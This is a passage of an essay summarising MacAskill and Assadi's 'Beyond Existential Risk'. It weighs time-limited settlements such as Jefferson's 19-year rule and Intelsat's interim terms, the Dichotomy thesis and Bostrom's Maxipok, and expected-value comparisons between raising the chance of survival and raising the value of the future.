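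Settling questions for only a fixed period can limit these drawbacks. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought gives the more recent example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

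If the utopia's ban had expired every 19 years, its supporters would have had to keep making the case for it. But citizens can't learn what the banned experience is like by voting on it, so they might have renewed the ban every time. Jefferson's rule would also make good laws expire, and few people would want the prohibition of slavery to lapse whenever a legislature failed to renew it.

### Comparing imperfect futures

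In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the idea that nearly every future is either almost worthless or close to the best. If Dichotomy were true, it would support Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. There would also be little reason to ask whether people should accept a future worth 0.4, because such a future would hardly ever occur.

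One argument for Dichotomy is that people need only limited resources to satisfy their selfish wants. Someone who owns a thousand galaxies can't use them all for her own comfort, so even a weak wish to do good might determine how she uses most of them. MacAskill and Assadi reply that she might fill them with temples to her favourite god, or collect galaxies as other people collect stamps.

Another argument is that the best use of resources may be at least a thousand times better than almost any other, so a future without it would be worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They ask the reader to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of her life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral life for the rest of the ten years. The three days would be better if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times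 as good as her own best. Most people probably wouldn't choose the three days, but they may be unable to imagine what they would be missing.

Even if the best use of resources is that much better, different groups may divide the galaxies between them. If a tenth of the galaxies go to people who use them in the best way and the rest produce almost nothing, the future is about a tenth as valuable as the best possible one. That share could be any size, so futures between worthless and best seem quite possible. The groups' shares at the time of settlement could matter for a very long time.

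A defender of Maxipok could make a weaker claim, that most of the things a society could lock in either make little difference to the future's value or destroy nearly all of it. Preventing catastrophes would then still be a good rule of thumb, but following it would sometimes be a mistake. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government, which would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if we do, the expected value is roughly P × K, counting catastrophe as 0. This is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, governments should choose the world government although it is the worse option, and its citizens might all endorse it without ever missing the lost value.

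We can use the same formula to compare improving an imperfect future with improving our chance of reaching it. Suppose we have an 80% chance of survival and expect a future worth 0.4. Raising its value to 0.45 would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival to 90%, since both increase the expected value from 0.32 to 0.36. MacAskill thinks that our chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but that we should expect a future worth less than 0.1. With values of exactly 80% and 0.1, making survival certain would add 0.02, while making the future as good as possible would add 0.72. These figures are upper limits and don't account for how easy each improvement would be to make.

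Someone who cares whether people endorse their future can count endorsement when comparing futures. She might prefer a future worth 0.4 that its people freely endorse to one worth 0.45 that somebody forced on them, but not if the endorsed future were worth only 0.01. The argument from complaints, by contrast, would imply that a shortfall of any size is acceptable.
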